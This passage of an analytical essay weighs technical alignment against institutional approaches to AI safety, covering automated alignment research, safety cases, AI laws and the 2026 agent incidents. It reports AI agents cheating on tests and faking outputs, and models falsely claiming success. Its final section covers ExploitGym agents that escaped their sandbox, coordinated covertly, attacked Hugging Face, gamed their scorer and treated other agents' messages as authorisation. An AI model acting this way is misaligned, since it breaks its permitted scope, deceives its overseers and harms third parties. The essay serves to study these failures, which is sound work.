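Leike moved to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where researchers have pursued the same plan. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study he wrote with Wen, Qiu and colleagues, argues that a shortage of human researchers limits progress, since there are far more promising ideas than people to test them. On this view, alignment is a technical problem that enough ordinary research will solve. The team built AI agents to study how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, and reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents such agents as a possible way for alignment research to keep up with models that already help to build their successors.

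A larger experiment followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could correct ten known faults in other models.

| Alignment failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user disagrees |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
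| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in material it is reading |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it has privately judged false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not |
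| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result, and a monitoring model then checked the code. Next, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their findings and worked for up to 48 hours. They could not use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

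The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half its gap to 1. Each fault had three to five tests, which the researchers combined with a geometric mean so that an agent could not neglect one. Results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, but their geometric mean is 0.43. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

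Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and models trained with them nearly always did better than the untrained model under Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The variety of tests mattered, because training against a single test did not carry over in this way.

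### The comparison with 28 researchers

For the human side, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's other abilities intact. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

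The comparison favoured the agents, which could try a method, see the score and try again, while the people submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The agents' result was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. Anthropic's headline figures for deception exaggerate the difference further by comparing 85 per cent for the agents with 20 per cent for the average human proposal. On the same page, Claude's best method is only 20 per cent ahead of the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine what the agents find. The agents do cost much less, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

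In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet had been working to improve the score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final figure, so the result is weaker evidence than a good score on an unseen test would be.

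The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection and that future agents might.

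Chen and colleagues note that all ten faults already had good tests, and that they did not check whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks. The agents would have nothing to optimise if a fault were new, very rare or visible only over days of work. The paper's narrower title describes the study better than the one on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The study is good evidence that ordinary research, much of it automated, can reduce measurable faults, but MIRI's argument is mainly about faults that people don't know how to measure.

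### Errors that reviewers would miss

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have explained why the harder part of the work may not be easy to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. It argues that the plan could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AI agents is secretly working against its developers.

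Researchers most need to know how a very capable AI acts when it has a real chance to do serious harm, but nobody can measure that safely. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those reveal. People are often bad at such judgments, and an AI agent trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they overlook. It may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is facing a test for scheming.

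The results must also add up to an overall judgment. Suppose five tests would each pass a dangerous model one time in ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five pass it is:

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that half of each test's failures come from one assumption that all five tests share. The chance that this assumption is wrong and all five tests pass the model is then 5 per cent, about 5,000 times the first figure. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, so a large amount of automated research may be worth much less than its volume suggests.

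Chen and colleagues cite this paper as a reason for choosing faults that a fixed test can score. The two studies are therefore compatible and differ mostly in tone. Bowkis and colleagues also think that researchers may become able to train AI on the harder tasks, either by breaking them into parts that people can check or by training on easier tasks and learning to predict what carries over.

### How much work is left?

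Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in between, in that order. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. In early 2026 a LessWrong contributor tried to quantify the scale by using AI models to estimate the person-years of work involved.

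| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, since 1971 | 3,000 to 6,000 so far |
| AI safety, since 2001 | 3,600 to 27,000 so far |

The contributor guessed that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done. The middle estimate of the work so far is 10,000 person-years, so the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, more than steam-engine safety took and far less than Apollo took. The full range of estimates gives a total of 18,000 to 270,000.

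These figures are mostly judgment, since nobody can measure what fraction of the problem is solved. One reader objected that a person-year achieves more now than it did in the nineteenth century. The contributor answered that the guess about progress already allowed for this, because it rested mainly on the last five years.

MIRI and the contributor disagree mainly about what kind of work remains. The contributor expects alignment to resemble air or nuclear safety, where engineers add one precaution after another and fix each flaw they find. If MIRI is right, much of the effort so far may not have helped, like years spent on a failed approach to P versus NP. The contributor finds that less plausible but can't rule it out, and thinks a missing discovery is most likely to be needed for controlling systems much smarter than people. Even on the more hopeful estimate, the research is "very likely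 not" going to finish in time, so the contributor wants the field to grow more than twice as fast and, if possible, to have more time.

### The state of the technique in late 2026

Developers publish test results for their own models, usually in a document called a system card. Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results from 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of its attempts. These tasks were artificial, and neither figure describes everyday use. But training had not reliably made the models honest about unfinished work, which is about as simple a requirement as a developer could set.

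OpenAI had a similar problem. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The decision followed a summer of incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

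Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain more fully, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

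Jain described this as a trade-off. A model that stops at every obstacle is of little use for long tasks, and OpenAI had made Astra less "lazy" when it met them. This persistence also makes a model more likely to do things it shouldn't. OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

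The ordinary-research view is that this is how the process should work, since the tests caught a fault that the company can now try to fix. MIRI could answer that the model became more capable and less aligned at the same time, and that the tests worked because the model was not good enough at hiding its behaviour. One model is not enough evidence to settle this disagreement, but it does show that OpenAI, weeks before a launch, had no quick way to make the model both persistent and restrained. Some methods of monitoring AI systems have also become less reliable as the systems have improved.

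One proposal for handling this uncertainty is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

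Requiring a safety case changes institutions by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Its value still depends on technical methods, because a safety case can be no better than the tests behind it. If the breakthrough view is right, an honest regulator would reject every safety case for a superintelligence, and the requirement would amount to a ban. A less careful regulator might approve the kind of persuasive but mistaken case that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

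### What would show that the technique is in hand?

A clean record in testing would not be enough. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the usual upper bound on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand therefore takes about three thousand clean tests, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. These bounds apply to real use only if the tests resemble it and the model cannot tell the two apart.

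Successful prediction would be better evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict the next one's faults. If developers published such forecasts before training each model, and outside testers found them accurate several times in a row, including for faults that had no test beforehand, that would suggest the developers understood what their training produces. It would also be a good sign if a method could identify which models in a set had secretly been given a bad goal by outsiders, and if it kept working on models more capable than those used to develop it.

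One sign that the technique is missing would be old faults that return in each stronger model, as dishonesty did in GPT-6.1 Astra. Another would be alignment scores that fall whenever a model recognises that nobody is testing it. A third would be a serious fault that people discover only after a safety case is approved.

MIRI would not accept even a long run of accurate forecasts as proof, because they would all concern systems too weak to take over. It says people lack a theory that links how a superintelligence behaves in training to how it behaves once it has real power, and it thinks they could fully test such a theory only once. Repeated failures of prediction could therefore show that the technique is missing, but even after many successes, people would still have to decide how far to trust the technique on a system that could overpower them.

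## The case that AI safety is mainly a matter of institutions

If researchers solved alignment, AI systems would do what their developers or users wanted, and some of those users would be fraudsters or armies. Many people therefore think alignment is the smaller part of making AI safe. Some hold this view because they believe current techniques are already good enough, others because they believe no safeguard built into a model could ever be enough.

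### Casper's two conditions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made one version of this case in March 2025, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He argued that alignment would be enough for safety only if the combined effects of many AI systems and organisations were harmless and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible.

Casper doubts both. If AI transforms the world and humanity survives, he expects either that one coalition will control the technology or that it will spread. He thinks lasting control by one coalition is unlikely, since the United States did not take over the world in the 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. But if AI spreads, some developers will almost certainly be malicious or reckless, and better alignment would give them more obedient tools.

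Judging by past wars and engineering disasters, he also thinks the chance is very small that an AI catastrophe would come from people who were following the best safety practices of their time. His main example is nuclear technology. He calls its alignment problem "virtually solved" because reactors produce power and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to, and he thinks the remaining danger is institutional.

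Some of the nuclear record supports him, such as the armed services' long delay in installing Sandia's safeguard against accidental explosions. But the hydrogen bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 did not do what its users wanted. Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) reports that the bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would stay inert. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. CFCs are another counterexample, since the chemists who introduced them were replacing gases known to be dangerous. Best practice can be badly wrong when a technology is new, as AI is.

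Casper wants AI safety researchers to prioritize government expertise, the transparency and accountability of developers, and preparation for disasters. He adds that talk of alignment is convenient for AI companies, because the systems they propose to build and align could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

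### The replies to Casper

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, commented on the LessWrong post that hardly anyone in the field believes alignment would be sufficient, and pointed out that MIRI itself had moved from technical research to governance. Casper answered that he cared about what people do rather than what they say, and that large parts of the field act as if alignment were enough. Byrnes thought this was circular if Casper was counting only the people who do technical work. Another commenter said they did technical work because it suited their skills, but gave almost all their donations to AI governance.

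Byrnes's more important objection was that alignment is still necessary. To avoid extinction, he wrote, people must either never build superintelligence, or both work out adequate safety practices and make sure that everyone relevant follows them. He compared this with research on dangerous viruses. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, he said, was still studying potential pandemic viruses under level 2 precautions (BSL-2), which he considers inadequate, but inventing level 4 laboratories, the most secure kind, was not a waste of time. He argued that some people should make that technology cheap and easy to use, others should press laboratories to use it, and others should argue against doing the research at all.

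Casper agreed that level 4 laboratories are good and that alignment solutions should exist. He objected that AI companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies, and that progress on it brings powerful AI sooner and makes misuse more dangerous. He also wrote of alignment that it was "more likely than not that we're already sufficiently good at it".

The main disagreement is over this last claim, because it implies that the technique already exists. Byrnes told Casper that he should have written two posts, one arguing that alignment is easy and another that governance is going badly. Byrnes was right to separate them, because governance could be going badly whether or not MIRI is right about alignment. The claim that alignment is good enough is harder to defend in late 2026, when developers still find in their own tests that their models cheat on impossible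 tasks and falsely claim success.

Another commenter, whose name is missing from the copies of the thread, thought Casper was wrong to call the institutional challenge never-ending. The commenter argued that if people can control or align systems much smarter than themselves, those systems will solve most of today's coordination problems, so the hard period would last a few decades at most. Casper replied that the disagreement seemed to depend on whether a small regime would take over the world, which he thinks unlikely. He added that this kind of view can justify harmful actions. The commenter said this misread the argument, because smarter systems could help people coordinate in honest ways without anyone seizing power. Casper apologised for implying that the commenter wanted humans to lose control, but did not answer the argument about coordination.

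But countries and companies would have to get through the race to build such systems with the institutions they have now. And some coordination problems don't come from a lack of intelligence. The Baruch Plan, for example, failed for lack of trust. Smarter advisers might have designed better verification, but Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Casper. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025, they argue that people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

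The case starts with the gap between inventing a method and using it widely. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. A tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help doctors decide whom to treat.

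Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask a model for a persuasive email, and so may an advertiser. The effective defences are therefore outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor still support alignment, which has made models less offensive and deters casual wrongdoers.

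Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can settle the risk of nuclear war that way. They also expect ordinary adoption to screen out badly misaligned systems. For instance, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important job.

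They recommend a policy of resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The policy includes early warning systems, duties to report failures, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which would limit who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or a ban on open models. They think such limits would be hard to enforce, because the know-how is already widespread, and would leave many people dependent on the same few models. One flaw could then affect all of those people, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

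Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals would be dangerous if their view of AI is wrong. Open models and more competition make society less dependent on a few companies, but would also make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Can resilience cope with the worst attacks?

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but not the one about risk. He wrote that AI gains abilities even its developers do not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

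Narayanan and Kapoor answered in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They agreed that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. The danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the tool. In their view restrictions would gain only a few months, because open models follow the best closed ones closely and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They also noted that software has been finding security flaws on a superhuman scale for years. The tools were free to everyone, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, but defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems.

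Cybersecurity is a favourable case for resilience, because a country can survive many successful attacks and learn from them. Suppose three independent defences each stop 90 per cent of attacks. The share that gets through all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

If AI makes attacks so easy that criminals launch 10,000 a year instead of 100, the expected number of successes rises from one every ten years to ten a year. That would be a nuisance if each success were a stolen password, but a catastrophe if each were an engineered pandemic. Wiesner and York raised the same objection to missile defence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that biological attacks require materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control access to these now. This is probably their best answer, but it works only as long as these requirements remain difficult to meet.

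Their claim that early tests will screen out misaligned systems is also too strong. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing, which fits their claim, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 even though it cheated on impossible coding tasks. Companies evidently accept some misalignment if a model is useful enough. Tests also wouldn't screen out the system MIRI worries about most, one clever enough to pass them.

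A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls for urgent work on both governance and alignment. Its author, who blogs as oliviahelens, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that the more important question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this concern in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they say that they did not mean to make adapting to AI sound easy, and that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

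They identify a more practical weakness in their follow-up essay. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their defences. They admit that the American federal government is bad at this, and that when they wrote, it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. Issuing an order to a few AI companies is much easier. If they are right, the missing institution is a government that can carry out ordinary policy.

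### Nielsen's matches

Nielsen, a physicist, agrees that the main defences must be outside the model, but he is much more worried. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from knowledge itself, because a deep understanding of nature helps people do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would speed up such discoveries, and might find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this possibility the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an obedient superintelligence may be nearly as dangerous as a rebellious one, because somebody will eventually ask it for something catastrophic.

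Nielsen's example of a weak safeguard comes from Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute trained on DNA from about 128,000 genomes. The developers left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and the resulting model is very bad at generating human viruses. But they released the model and its training code openly, so Nielsen thinks others could easily put the missing knowledge back. Some would have a good reason to do so, since gene therapy uses viruses that can enter human cells. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open language model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

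Nielsen compares alignment to making matches safe. People mostly protect themselves from fire in other ways, with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades. He says the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, about 1.7 per cent of its economy. The study he cites is about the total cost of fire, so the figure may include damage as well as prevention.

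The comparison with matches leaves out some of the safety gained through better design. American regulators have required child-resistant cigarette lighters since 1994, and safety matches are harder to light by accident than the ones they replaced. These devices prevent accidents but do nothing to stop an arsonist, which is roughly Nielsen's view of alignment. A bigger problem with the comparison is that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a match, would have goals and would look for gaps in the rules meant to contain it. Nielsen accepts that this could happen, but he treats it as one case of a wider problem. He compares alignment to an Olympic swimmer's strong arms, which the swimmer needs but would do badly by training alone.

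His argument also calls for a lot of new technology. When he makes it, alignment researchers usually agree that governance matters too. He replies that governance is only a small part of what is needed, because "the structure of reality is not legislated". He mentions wearable devices that would detect a new pathogen and adjust the wearer's immune system, and buildings secured against airborne disease. Securing buildings is less far-fetched than it sounds, since secure laboratory space costs very roughly $1,000 per square foot, within a small multiple of the price of property in San Francisco. He is also interested in encryption that would let someone check an order for synthetic DNA without seeing the customer's design. Most of these techniques don't exist yet, though they are meant to protect the world from AI's discoveries rather than to control AI itself.

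Nielsen thinks institutions are needed because markets reward some kinds of safety and not others. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen about 50-fold in fifty years, because a crash is obvious and immediately hurts the airline's business. Markets reward much of alignment for the same reason. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racial slurs soon after its release, and later companies had a strong commercial reason to train their models to behave. But customers don't pay for defences that protect everyone, just as soda makers' customers didn't pay for clean air over St Helens.

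Nielsen's most serious charge is that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He argues that training models on human ratings helped make ChatGPT polite enough to succeed, and that its success set off a race to build superintelligence. He says he desperately hopes he is wrong. The charge is hard to test, because companies with ruder chatbots might have started the same race a year or two later. The effect of alignment research also depends on its purpose, since a method that makes a chatbot more pleasant speeds up sales, while one that detects hidden goals might give a company a reason to delay a release.

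### Market power and incentives

In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders distinguish the faults of AI from those of the economy around it. They imagine a doctor whose AI assistant saves time. The same software could let the doctor listen to patients for longer, or let managers give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

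Schneier and Sanders say that developers have worked hard on faults that make AI harder to sell, such as falling for simple tricks, but have put less effort into reducing flattery and false confidence, which please users. The study by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation, since its agents found training methods that reduced both flattery and false confidence in small models. But it does not show that a company could remove them cheaply from a commercial product.

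In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a similar argument about jobs. They say that the direction of technology is a choice, and that those with power often choose machines that replace workers over tools that make workers more productive. Taxes encourage this choice. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective American tax rate was over 25 per cent on labour but only about 5 per cent on equipment and software after a reform in 2017.

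Suppose a worker does a job for $100 and software can do it for $110.

| | Cost before tax | Tax rate | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | $100 | 25% | $125.00 |
| Software | $110 | 5% | $115.50 |

The firm saves $9.50 by replacing the worker, even though the software uses $10 more of society's resources. Taxing labor and software at the same rate would remove the incentive to make that replacement without requiring any new technology.

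Schneier and Sanders want companies to pay the environmental costs of AI. They also want higher taxes on profits, stronger antitrust enforcement and company directors who answer to more than their main shareholders. They point to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built with properly licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower. They oppose pauses in AI research because they think a pause treats a social problem as a technical one.

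These reforms are a good answer to the harms Schneier and Sanders describe, and governments know how to carry them out. The reforms do much less about the dangers that worry MIRI or Nielsen. Breaking up large AI companies could create more competitors, each with a reason to hurry. Public ownership removes the profit motive, but governments developed nuclear weapons without that motive, and a public laboratory could also build a system it cannot control. Schneier and Sanders do not discuss superintelligence, so their essay does not answer the case for a technical breakthrough.

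### What the laws require in late 2026

Most of the rules for advanced AI require developers to write, publish or report something, which any large company can do.

| Rule | Main requirement | Do developers know how to meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents | Yes |
| California's companion chatbot law | Tell users they are talking to a machine, and have a procedure for talk of suicide | Yes, though models may not follow the procedure reliably |
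| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Yes |
| Illinois's audit law | Submit to an audit | Yes, for anything auditors can check |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the largest risks, and report serious incidents | Partly |

Both Californian laws took effect in January 2026. The frontier law's strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. Some companies might prefer paying the fine to complying, as Lord Derby feared soda-makers would. The law also lets each company write its own plan, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

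New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to achieve a result, which might be impossible for a superintelligence. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

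An audit law like Illinois's can make a safety plan more credible, since an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. But an auditor cannot certify that a model is aligned if nobody knows how to measure alignment.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

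The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control under the code of practice that accompanies the Act.

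Of these rules, this one comes closest to being technology-forcing, and it works much like the "best practicable means" duty in the Alkali Act of 1874. Developers of current models can do a lot to comply through tests, security and limits on access. But with a superintelligence, the Commission might have to either accept measures that nobody can show to be adequate or keep the model off the market.

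Even the duty to report incidents has gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues from this case that regulators should interpret the Act in light of its purpose, because similar events may otherwise go unreported. As further examples of the risk, it cites a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events, although the Act allows European regulators to share what they learn with American ones. Developers already know how to report a break-in, so better drafting and enforcement could close these gaps without any advance in alignment.

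## The AI agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI calls the July attack on Hugging Face the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking somebody without authorisation. Two other incidents became public that summer. In each case, the failure may have been in the models' behaviour, the engineering around them, the company running them, or some combination of these. The companies' own accounts support more than one explanation.

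### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and tells it to use that flaw to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

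OpenAI later invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a shared software service as a message board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran, without the usual safeguards, on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

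The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that the trouble began two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide not to stop the test |
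| 4 to 6 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 7 to 8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face until it cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 to 20 July | An alert on OpenAI's own network leads it to suspect its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

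The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its code. Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it already had. In the meantime, agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

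### What the agents wanted

METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and judged that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' records.

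The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because by METR's count most of the 100 had both motives. 97 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. An AI model did the sorting, and METR did not have time to check it closely. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also describes agents reasoning at length about the scorer. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

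The attack was also pointless. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed days before the attack.

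Many of them were stuck on tasks that may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Compared with any other task, the chance that an unsolved one came up was higher by a factor of:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A test without those tasks might never have led to an attack, but the difficulty doesn't excuse the agents. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. METR found from their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, that they often recognised Hugging Face as out of bounds. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a person,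 but none did.

Some agents treated messages from other agents as permission. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

### Did the model fail, or the company?

OpenAI found that its training had encouraged the behaviour. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents looked for shortcuts in their environment more and more often, and those that cheated successfully earned high scores. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. This fits the argument that the technique is missing, since developers rewarded good results and got a model that pursued them by any means.

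MIRI's prediction that capable systems will seek access and control, whatever their goal, also fits the incidents fairly well. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents showed a general interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials. The agents tried to fool automatic checks, and about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained faked outputs, all of them small experiments. But METR found few signs that the agents were trying to hide from people, so they were not the patient deceivers that worry MIRI most.

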